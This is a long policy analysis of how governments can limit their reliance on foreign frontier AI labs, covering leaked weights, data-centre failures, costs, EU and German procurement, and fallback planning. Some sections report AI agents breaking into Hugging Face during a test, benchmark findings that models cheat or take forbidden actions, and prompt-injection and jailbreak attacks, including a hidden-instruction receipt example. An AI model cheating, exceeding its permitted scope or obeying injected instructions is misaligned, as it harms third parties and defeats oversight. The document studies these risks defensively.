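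By March 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most powerful models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve included Amazon and Cohere but not Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Mistral has since signed the EU's code of practice, which commits the makers of the riskiest models to write such a policy. Customers can hold a company to what it has published, but OpenAI's policy did not prevent its models from breaking into Hugging Face in July.

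Mistral has already lost control of a model. Its chief executive said that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked it. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and the Mistral model in January 2024.

Mistral and Cohere let customers install models on their own machines, which protects those customers from being cut off. But RAND considers it critical to keep all copies of secret weights in a few closely watched systems, and each copy a customer holds makes that harder. A ministry may be safer with its own copy even if the model is then easier to steal.

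DeepSeek made a more elementary mistake by leaving a database open to anyone on the internet, without a password. The cloud security company Wiz found it in January 2025. *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database* (2025) describes more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone else had found it first.

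The chats in the exposed database came from people using DeepSeek's hosted service. A hospital running a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own machines would not have had its patients' records in that database. A customer therefore needs to judge DeepSeek's hosted service and its open-weight models separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic have many more recorded incidents than Mistral or Cohere, but this is weak evidence that they are less secure. Anthropic found its test accidents by searching old runs, and a small lab that has never searched would have no such accidents on record, whatever its models had done. A small lab also has fewer customers to notice problems and fewer journalists asking about them. A ministry that hears of no break-in at a domestic provider should find out whether anyone has looked for one and, if so, whether that person worked for the provider.

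### The fire in Daejeon

A government that runs AI at home also takes on the ordinary risks of a data centre. On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. The shutdown that followed stopped 647 government systems, including those for mobile identity cards and postal banking. The fire had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that domestic ownership does not prevent such outages.

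A fire at a data centre owned by the South Korean state destroyed G-Drive, an online store where civil servants kept their working documents. No hacker or foreign government was involved. Korea JoongAng Daily's *NIRS fire destroys government's cloud storage system, no backups available* (2025) put the loss at 858 terabytes. Officials had no outside backup, which they blamed on the system's size. One ministry had told its staff to keep all their work on G-Drive.

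The fire shows that owning a system does not give a government a backup. It is not evidence that governments are worse at preventing fires, since a foreign company's data centre can burn down too. If the tax authority in the earlier example had kept its open-weight fallback in the same building as its other systems, it would have lost both in a fire like this one.

AI models are easier to back up than G-Drive in one respect, because the weights of even a very large model take up only a few terabytes. A ministry can cheaply keep copies in several cities, but a second set of processors to run them on is expensive. A ministry could save money by arranging to borrow another ministry's machines in an emergency, provided it has tested the arrangement beforehand.

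### Models that cheat

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test, so a buyer might reasonably prefer a model that is less inclined to cheat. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

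OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the tracker, reports the highest rates, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

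American companies made both the best and the worst models. Google's two models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are much further apart than Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which come from rival companies. This may be partly because Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation, but a ministry could still have bought it from the same supplier. Choosing a country, or even a company, therefore does not settle most of this risk.

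The developer still matters somewhat. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, which is unlikely to be luck. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, and Nvidia is American, so the weakness isn't limited to Chinese developers. InternetUA mentions no result for Mistral or Cohere, the two companies a European or Canadian ministry would most want to compare.

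Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It developed some other new tests with Nvidia, whose models nonetheless did badly. A more serious concern is that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places. That is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

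A low rate of misbehaviour on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a hacking test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations. It defined cheating as leaving the permitted area or doing something the rules forbade, and it had not told any model to cheat. All five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out. AISI used another AI model to find the cheating and warns that it probably missed some.

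### Models that obey the wrong person

Cheating is a danger mainly when a model works on its own for a long time. An office that reads documents from the public faces a more immediate risk from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read and the model follows them. For example, a taxpayer might add tiny print to a scanned receipt telling the model to mark the return as checked.

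The open-weight models did much worse against prompt injection. According to InternetUA, Gray Swan put the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed at 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google made both the model most resistant to injection and the one most prone to cheating, so a buyer has to know which weakness matters for the job.

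In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

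The Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad, which gives it a political interest in CAISI's results. Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and nine months later he gave Anthropic's foreign customers a different reason to believe that. The political interest probably does not explain the finding, because Gray Swan's results for newer models point the same way as CAISI's.

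A tax authority that hosts Kimi in its own data centre would keep its returns in the country, but a taxpayer would be more likely to succeed in giving the model instructions. The authority could limit the damage by letting the model read returns but not approve them, and by having people check a random sample. These safeguards would cost money that a comparison of prices per question leaves out.

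### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about three to eight months, largely because researchers use different tests. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at three months in October 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the period since January 2026, a capability gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

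CAISI (2026) arrived at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the lag was only about two months. CAISI committed itself to its tests before it saw the results, and some of them were private. The difference between public and private tests is especially large in programming:

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
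| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing bugs in software projects (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting software tools in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 78% |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, partly estimated | 71% |

The private test is better evidence of how a model will handle a ministry's own software, because a developer may have trained its model on the public questions or on similar ones. A buyer who looked only at the first three rows might conclude that the two models were nearly interchangeable.

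Two months after CAISI tested DeepSeek, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) later called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and rated it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old by then.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched frontier models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI put the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

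Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the July test of browser exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from that test alone and is less certain than its estimates for other models.

### Which work tolerates the gap

CAISI's method also helps to show when a weaker model is good enough. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

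1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A student whose ability matches a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. CAISI measures ability in points, and every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on the same question are about 12.5 times as high.

This means that if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than 99 per cent of the time, and the ministry would notice little difference. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would do so 93 per cent of the time, and if DeepSeek solves it 5 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would do so about 40 per cent of the time. These figures average over very different subjects, but in general a lag of several months matters little for easy work and a great deal for work near the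 limit of what models can do.

Open-weight models should therefore be good enough for sorting letters, translating leaflets, summarising meetings and copying figures from clean forms. They may not be good enough for reading crumpled receipts. Epoch AI found that they trailed the leading models by about seven months in a test that used photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and the best score in that test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. When models improve that quickly, one that is seven months behind can be much worse. The tax authority would have to try both kinds of model on its own receipts.

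The gap between open-weight and leading closed models matters most for finding unknown flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol had jumped well above the earlier trend in hacking skill, and that no open-weight model had reached their level in July. It was therefore hard to predict from past gaps when one would.

Attackers need less skill when somebody else has already found the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The model identified the flaws from the repaired code, which the developers had published. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Ministries need to install updates quickly whichever model they buy.

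### What the cheaper models cost

On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model promoted as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

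Whether Ergo saves money depends on what its failures cost. Suppose Opus costs €1 per task and Ergo €0.10. Ergo saves €0.90 per task but fails on 20 more tasks in every hundred, so the saving disappears if finding and fixing a failure costs more than €4.50 on average (0.90 / 0.20). Half an hour of a programmer's time costs far more than that. If a computer can check the answers automatically and pass only the failures to Opus, Ergo probably saves money.

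Open-weight models aren't always much cheaper than closed ones. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* compares the cost per task of running a standard set of tests at the highest settings. Kimi K3 cost $0.95, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, while Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 and GLM-5.2 cost $0.47. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

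AISI found larger savings on hacking tasks. On tasks where both models reliably succeeded, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. In a second comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. If the cheaper model is good enough, a security team that scans a lot of code could use the savings to run many more scans.

All these comparisons use the prices that companies charge for access over the internet, which are a poor guide to the cost of running a model on one's own machines. A cloud company can rent idle processors to other customers, but a ministry pays for its machines whether anyone uses them or not. If each processor costs $3 an hour, the 64 that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 cost about $1.7 million a year. That would buy about 1.6 million of the test tasks at GPT-5.6 Sol's price. A ministry with less work than that would pay extra to host Kimi itself,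 but nobody else could withdraw or change the model.

It would also need people who can run the model, because downloading the weights doesn't provide that expertise. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance thinks the outcome of an attack on a firm with twenty employees depends on whether somebody there can run a model on the logs and understand the answer.

### National budgets

Governments have put tiny sums into their own models compared with American spending. Brookings expects five American companies to invest $700 billion in 2026, or about $80 million an hour. The entire €37.4 million budget of OpenEuroLLM, an EU-backed project to build open language models, would cover about half an hour of that spending, and the 530 billion won (about $390 million) that South Korea set aside in 2025 for five teams of model developers would cover about five hours.

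Private investors have given Mistral more. Kaufmann reports that in September 2025 the company announced investments of about €1.7 billion. The five American companies spend about that amount in a day. The investments valued Mistral at nearly €12 billion.

This comparison makes the smaller projects look more hopeless than they are, because the American companies are also building data centres for millions of cloud customers. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet it produced a model about six months behind the frontier. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, so it can raise far more than it earns, but a lab can evidently get close to the frontier without spending anywhere near $700 billion.

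Part of the reason may be that the leading labs paid for some of the work. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese labs of using millions of exchanges with American models to train their own, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Axios also reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smugglers. A European government could hardly plan on either method. To follow the leaders legally, it would probably have to spend more than the Chinese labs did for the same result or accept a longer lag.

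Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence told Kaufmann that he thinks Mistral can compete on data sovereignty, legal compliance, transparency and control over infrastructure, and that whether it can soon overtake the Americans is not the main question. Competing on these strengths is a more affordable aim than Wildberger's, and it suits the many public tasks that can be done with a model that lags behind the best. But a buyer who pays extra for a better-controlled model should be able to see evidence of that control, and there is no public evidence of how well Mistral secures its model weights.

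## What governments have chosen, and which harms each choice addresses

Most of the programmes that governments cite as ways to rely less on American AI were under way before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and several began before the June cut-off. The European Commission published its main proposal nine days before Anthropic received Washington's order, and Germany had invited bids for its government AI cloud the previous October. The incidents made these programmes easier to defend but were not why governments started them. A programme meant to stop foreign governments from switching off a service may do little to protect against intruders.

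### The EU's sovereignty package

The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) describes the Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June, which consists of a proposed law on chips, a proposed law on cloud computing and AI, a strategy for open-source software, and a roadmap for AI in the energy system. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology that keeps hospitals and energy grids running.

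*European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036, the largest sum in the package. Chips would get €120 billion more than before, cloud computing and AI (including very large AI computing centres) €100 billion, and open-source software €2 billion, spread over seven years. Open Future notes that these figures are mostly mobilisation targets rather than a budget, meaning that the Commission hopes investors and governments will raise the money between them.

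The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act matters most for a ministry that is choosing a provider. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended such a law in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, a newsletter from a transatlantic think tank, says the act's aim is to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" for sensitive public services. GMF adds that the June order reinforced Europeans' existing doubts about American reliability.

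In the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the explanatory text reports that three companies from outside the EU control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The remedy is a scale of four assurance levels for the cloud services that public bodies buy, which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises:

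- Level 1: the infrastructure is in the EU.
- Level 2: the provider can demonstrate independence from countries outside the EU.
- Level 3: the service also meets criteria for European ownership, control and staff.
- Level 4: the whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU.

Each government would decide which level its public services need, in four steps:

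1. Within a year of the law's entry into force, and every two years after that, it identifies the public activities that use cloud services and help to preserve public order.
2. For each activity it considers how sensitive the data are, the risk that a foreign state or company gets at them unlawfully, and the risk of disruption. It then chooses level 2, 3 or 4.
3. It sends the results to the Commission within three months, and the Commission can impose a different level.
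4. If the present service falls short, the public body moves to another within 12 months.

Activities outside this group need only level 1. A public body may buy a service below the required level if no adequate service meets it, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

The required level depends heavily on the first step. For example, a national tax authority needs at least level 2 if its government decides that reading tax returns helps to preserve public order. Otherwise, an American company's data centre in Frankfurt would presumably be enough.

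In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Open Future's Zuzanna Warso expect about 70 per cent of public activities to stay at level 1. They also find that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign" clouds involving the big American companies, and that the assessment ignores hardware. They conclude that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. At level 3, the Commission could still admit providers from countries it recognises, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

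The 70 per cent is a serious fault if the aim is to create a market for European companies. It matters less if the aim is to prevent foreign interference, since a town library's catalogue hardly needs that protection. Irion's other proposal, to make several vendors the default, deserves more caution. The Commission would only require governments to consider whether a multi-vendor strategy is appropriate. Irion's default is better for a service that must not stop, but if the service handles tax returns, a second vendor with live data would give thieves another place to steal them from.

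The risk assessment covers two of the five harms, loss of service (which it calls disruption) and, in part, data exposure. It covers unlawful foreign access to data, but not a criminal gang breaking into a European provider. The Commission leaves technical security mostly to other laws and to a cloud certification scheme that the EU has not yet adopted. The assessment does not address stolen weights or a lab whose models attack third parties.

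The proposal would also take effect slowly. If it entered into force at the end of 2027, governments would have until the end of 2028 to complete their first assessments, and the last public bodies might move a year later. GMF notes that President Trump will have left office before many of the package's provisions take effect. They could still be useful if a later president issued a similar order, but they offer no protection against an order issued next spring.

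They may also change before then. Parliament and the member states' governments have an equal say in the law, as the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) explains, and it was still in progress in mid-November. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own quality-control body, gave the Commission's analysis of the law's effects a negative opinion for the second time in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

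### A European open model

The Commission is also funding a model. On 13 February 2026, it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition with funding for a single project, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing partnership. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced the result on 19 June. The winner, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

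The announcement came a week after the June order, but it was not an emergency response, because the competition had begun four months before the order. The project's design would still help in a cut-off, because if Domyn's consortium publishes the weights, any ministry with enough processors can keep a copy that neither the US nor the Italian government can withdraw.

The Commission's promise that the model will perform at the forefront is harder to believe. The Commission asked for more than 400 billion parameters, which it called the scale of the world's most advanced systems. A month later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has seven times as many. A smaller model can be better than a larger one, but even Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. A ministry would be wise to plan only for a useful fallback for reading and writing in Maltese or Slovene.

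The Commission also sided with Gomez in the argument over champions, at least for this competition, by funding only one project. If Domyn's consortium fails, the competition will have produced no other model.

### What Germany has bought

Germany's largest purchase of this kind was under way long before Wildberger's interview. His ministry's tender, dated 22 October 2025 (Publications Office of the EU, *BMDS AI Platform*, 2025), invited companies to provide a secure and sovereign cloud platform for AI applications and specified that two suppliers would share the contract.

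*KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, from EU procurement records, that the ministry received six bids and signed on 19 May 2026 with T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom company, and the IT firm SVA. The contract is worth at most €249.6 million over up to four years. *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* (Langkamp) reports that it could go ahead only after Google and the German IT firm adesso had withdrawn formal complaints. One of the first applications will be KIPITZ, an assistant that summarises documents, translates and helps to speed up planning approvals.

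Wildberger said the administration would run on "infrastructure that we control ourselves". That fairly describes the data centres, but he bought computing power and software tools, not a frontier model. Having two suppliers is the more important protection. If intruders forced T-Systems to shut down, a ministry could order from SVA under terms already agreed, provided it had built its application to run on both.

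A second German contract is almost identical in size but quite different in purpose. On 29 April GovTech Platforms, a subsidiary of an association to which Wildberger's ministry belongs, agreed to spend up to €250 million through the IT company Bechtle. Bechtle runs a portal where public projects can order from seven clouds, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cornelißen found that the two contracts had different buyers and winners, and found no evidence that the awards were connected. Within three weeks, one public buyer had chosen domestic control and another had chosen access to a wide range of suppliers, including American ones.

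Some companies work with both Bechtle and SVA. STACKIT, the cloud of the Schwarz retail group, is in Bechtle's portal and says it also supplies the infrastructure for SVA's consortium. A ministry that ran its main system with SVA and bought its backup from STACKIT through the portal might have both in the same company's data centres, and no one would notice without comparing the contracts.

Germany's ministries may also have been less dependent than Wildberger's interview suggested. In *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025) at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS examined the language-model projects the federal administration had developed itself. They found that most projects ran open models from outside Europe on the state's own hardware. Staff could replace a model with low to medium effort, and no outside company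 was essential to running the applications. The systems only assisted officials, so an outage would not have stopped the administration's work.

The study is on the digital ministry's website and predates every incident in this debate. The researchers collected their data in early 2025 and left out cloud infrastructure and any systems the administration hadn't built. They mention other evidence that officials use AI tools their employers haven't provided, and an official who pastes a draft law into a private chatbot account exposes it whatever the ministry has installed. Still, the study describes a working alternative that is far cheaper than a frontier lab. Wachsmann and colleagues do recommend that Germany consider a European open model of its own, mainly to stay independent of dominant developers in the long run.

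*Wissenschaftliche Vorbereitung eines LLMs für die öffentliche Verwaltung*, a study for Austria's innovation ministry (BMIMI), makes "diversity instead of monoculture" the guiding principle for language models in public administration.

### Canada, South Korea, Britain and Australia

Canada and Germany also acted before the June order, signing their declaration on AI in February 2026, four months before Carney complained about the order. The alliance fits his wish for more than one option, and it gives German buyers a political reason to consider Cohere. But the declaration doesn't move any ministry's work to another provider, and it would protect Germany from an American order only once a Canadian or German system was ready to use.

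South Korea set aside 530 billion won for domestic model developers in 2025. A reason for that funding emerged the next year, when SK Telecom lost its early access to Mythos at the White House's request.

In 2025, Britain announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies and research. The unit predates both the June order and the July break-in, although Narayan later cited the order as a reason for having domestic capabilities.

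Australia had the most direct grievance, because OpenAI's models entered the systems of four of its government agencies. It had already announced an AI safety institute in November 2025. An institute that tests models addresses that harm better than a domestic cloud would, because the models could enter the agencies' systems whether or not the agencies were OpenAI customers. The agencies' own defences matter more than either measure.

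### Contracts that let a customer leave

A government can do a lot for much less than the price of a data centre. Exit terms are the cheapest first step, because the government negotiates them before it signs, while the provider is still trying to win the contract.

A ministry's lawyers would have to settle at least these points:

- What the provider hands back. This includes documents, the examples used for fine-tuning, the instructions that ministry staff wrote for the model and the records of what it did, all in a format another company can read.
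- How long the provider keeps the old service running while the customer moves, and at what price.
- When the provider deletes the customer's data, and how it proves that it has.
- Which events let the customer leave early. A serious breach, a change of owner and the withdrawal of a model by government order all belong on the list.

EU law already helps customers switch cloud providers. The Commission describes the Data Act as removing key sources of vendor lock-in, and from January 2027 providers may generally no longer charge customers for switching. But a tax authority would still have to rewrite its software for a different model, which was most of the four months' work in the earlier example.

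Exit terms help when a customer chooses to leave, for instance because a breach has destroyed its trust in the provider. They help much less in a cut-off, when the provider may be legally unable to keep the old service running for even a day. The deletion clause also limits the harm from later breaches, because intruders can't steal data the lab has already deleted.

### A fallback that someone has tested

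For a sudden loss of service, the customer needs a replacement that already works. The tax authority could prepare one like this:

1. It lists the tasks that cannot wait and decides how long each may stop. Refunds might tolerate three days in spring and three weeks in autumn.
2. It collects a few thousand old or invented returns for which inspectors know the right answers.
3. It runs them through the fallback model and adjusts the instructions until the error rate is acceptable. Instructions written for one model often work less well with another.
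4. It switches the main model off for a day, in a quiet month, and sees what breaks.
5. It repeats the exercise whenever either model changes.

The fallback does not have to be as good as the main system. Suppose 200,000 returns arrive each day in the busy season, and the main system can process 250,000 a day and the fallback 150,000. If a cut-off lasts 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, the authority builds up a backlog of 950,000 returns and clears it within 19 days of the service coming back. Without a fallback, the backlog would be 3.8 million returns and would take 76 days to clear after the service came back.

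### An open-weight model on the state's own machines

The German projects show that this is practical for routine work. After downloading the weights and checking the files, the authority's security staff would close the machine's outgoing internet connections, so the model can't send anything out if it misbehaves or follows a taxpayer's hidden instructions. They would keep the model from approving refunds and try to trick it with doctored receipts. Then they would store copies of the weights in at least two cities and name the people who can start the system at night.

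The authority could use the local model every day for work that can wait, such as translating leaflets and summarising meetings, to avoid paying for idle processors. In an emergency, it would pause that work and use the processors for tax returns. Daily use would also keep its staff in practice.

Public bodies could also share machines. The Commission's proposal includes a voluntary "EuroCloud Federation", in which one public body could let another use its data centre and charge no more than its costs. A small country could then keep a fallback in a neighbour's data centre. It would have to trust the neighbour, and the fallback might not be available if both countries had an emergency at the same time.

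### What banks already have to do

Financial regulators have dealt with this kind of dependence for longer than digital ministries have. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to manage the risk that a technology supplier fails.

Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts and marks those that support critical functions. Before signing such a contract, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for something else. It also needs an exit plan for critical functions. Supervisors combine the registers to see how many banks would stop operating if one supplier did, which no single bank can see on its own. They designate the most important suppliers as critical, and an EU authority can inspect those companies directly, make recommendations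 and fine them for refusing to cooperate.

The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A bank that used Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore relied on two suppliers that were equally hard to replace, Amazon and Anthropic, but the list put only Amazon under supervision.

Britain's version also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a company a "critical third party" if the company's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then set resilience rules for that company and require it to run tests and report incidents.

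Neither system forbids banks from using the same supplier or caps a supplier's market share. Regulators mainly want to know about the concentration and to make the supplier more resilient. This approach avoids forcing a bank to leave a well-protected provider for a worse one, though critics of concentration may find it timid.

A government could copy the register for its own ministries without passing a law, at the cost of a few salaries. Six ministries might report six different AI suppliers, and an official who asked which model each product uses might learn that all six run on Claude. It would have been better to know that before the June order.

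### Britain's attempt to diversify 5G

The nearest precedent for diversifying a whole national market is discouraging. In January 2020 Britain limited the Chinese company Huawei to 35 per cent of the radio equipment in its 5G mobile networks and kept it out of the most sensitive parts. In May the United States tightened its export controls, which made it much harder for Huawei to get chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could not be confident about Huawei equipment built with substitute chips. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

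Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, told Parliament that the year's restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The restrictions, imposed for security, also made the market more concentrated by leaving operators with only two large suppliers, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland.

In November 2020 the government published a diversification strategy with an initial £250 million. The strategy aimed to keep Ericsson and Nokia healthy, attract new suppliers and promote open interfaces, which let an operator combine equipment from different makers in the same mast. A year later the government and the four mobile operators adopted a joint ambition to carry 35 per cent of mobile traffic over networks with such interfaces by 2030.

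New suppliers won some business. Vodafone planned 2,500 open sites, with Samsung among the suppliers. But in 2025 VodafoneThree, formed by the merger of two of the four operators, gave its main network contracts, worth about £2 billion, to Ericsson and Nokia. Five years of public support had not changed which companies an operator chose for its biggest orders. Operators want equipment that works at every site and a supplier that will still exist in ten years, and the government's grants were small compared with these contracts.

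AI differs from 5G in ways that favour diversification. A ministry can change models without replacing equipment on masts, several labs already compete, and anyone can download a fairly good model. The 5G precedent is more relevant to European frontier labs. The Commission wants buyers to give credit for contributions to Europe's cloud and AI industry, but under its proposal such criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive". A slightly better American bid would still win, much as Ericsson and Nokia did in 5G.

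### Matching the tools to the harms

The table compares what each tool does about a failure at a frontier lab. It includes audits and inspections, and ordinary defences such as installing updates quickly, because they fill gaps the other tools leave.

| Tool | Data exposure | Tampering | Model theft | Harm to outsiders | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms | Deletion clauses reduce what intruders can find | Let the customer leave afterwards | No effect | No effect | Help with a planned move, hardly with a sudden cut-off |
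| Tested second provider | Worse if both hold live data | May reveal errors that only one model makes | No effect | No effect | Strong, unless both fail together |
| Open-weight model on state machines | Strong against a breach at the lab; the state must guard its own machines | Later intruders at the lab can't alter a saved copy; earlier faults remain | No effect | No effect | Strong |
| Sovereign cloud | Helps against foreign legal demands, less against intruders | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Helps if the model can also stay |
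| Domestic frontier lab | Depends on the lab's security | Depends on the lab's security | Adds weights to steal | Adds a possible source of accidents | Protects against foreign orders |
| Register and supervision of critical suppliers | Can raise suppliers' standards | Can raise suppliers' standards | Little effect | Little effect | Reveals shared dependence |
| Audits and inspections of labs | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk | Reduce outages, not political cut-offs |
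| The ministry's own defences | Little effect on data at the lab | Limit what a bad model can do | Limit damage from attacks with a stolen model | Protect the ministry as a possible victim | Little effect |

The expensive programmes mostly address the harm in the last column. The alternatives that governments buy do almost nothing to address harm to outsiders, which started the German debate.

After a **data breach at its provider**, the tax authority should first reduce the data the provider holds. It should stop sending live returns until it knows how the intruders got in, find out whose returns the lab was holding, and warn those taxpayers. It should then give the retention period as much attention as the choice of company. If the authority sends 20 million returns a year and the provider keeps each for 30 days, intruders will find about 1.6 million on an average day, compared with about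 55,000 if the provider deletes each return after one day. The authority could also remove names and bank details before sending a return, because a model can add up receipts without them. If the provider can't explain the breach or won't shorten the retention period, the authority should use its exit terms and preferably move the reading to its own machines. It should not add a second provider that also receives live returns.

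**A break-in that hurt only outsiders**, like the one in July, gives the authority no reason to move its returns that week, because its data are still in place and the service still works. It should act as a possible victim would: replace credentials that may be exposed, install updates, separate the software that opens taxpayers' files from everything else, and check that it has a model willing to analyse malicious code. It should also ask its provider about monitoring, since a lab that took days to notice its own agents inside another company might be equally slow to notice a thief among its customers' files. If the answers reveal weak monitoring, that is a reason to leave, whatever the lab's nationality.

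**After a cut-off**, the authority needs to switch to its fallback the same day, and to change its plan afterwards only if the fallback had a weakness. If it moved from one American lab to another, it should check whether a broader order would have stopped both, and add downloaded weights or a provider outside the United States. If it had no fallback, it should prepare one before the next filing season, even if the original model returns within three weeks. It can then go back to that model if it is still the best at reading receipts. It would need to keep the local system running in the meantime, most easily by continuing to use it to translate leaflets.
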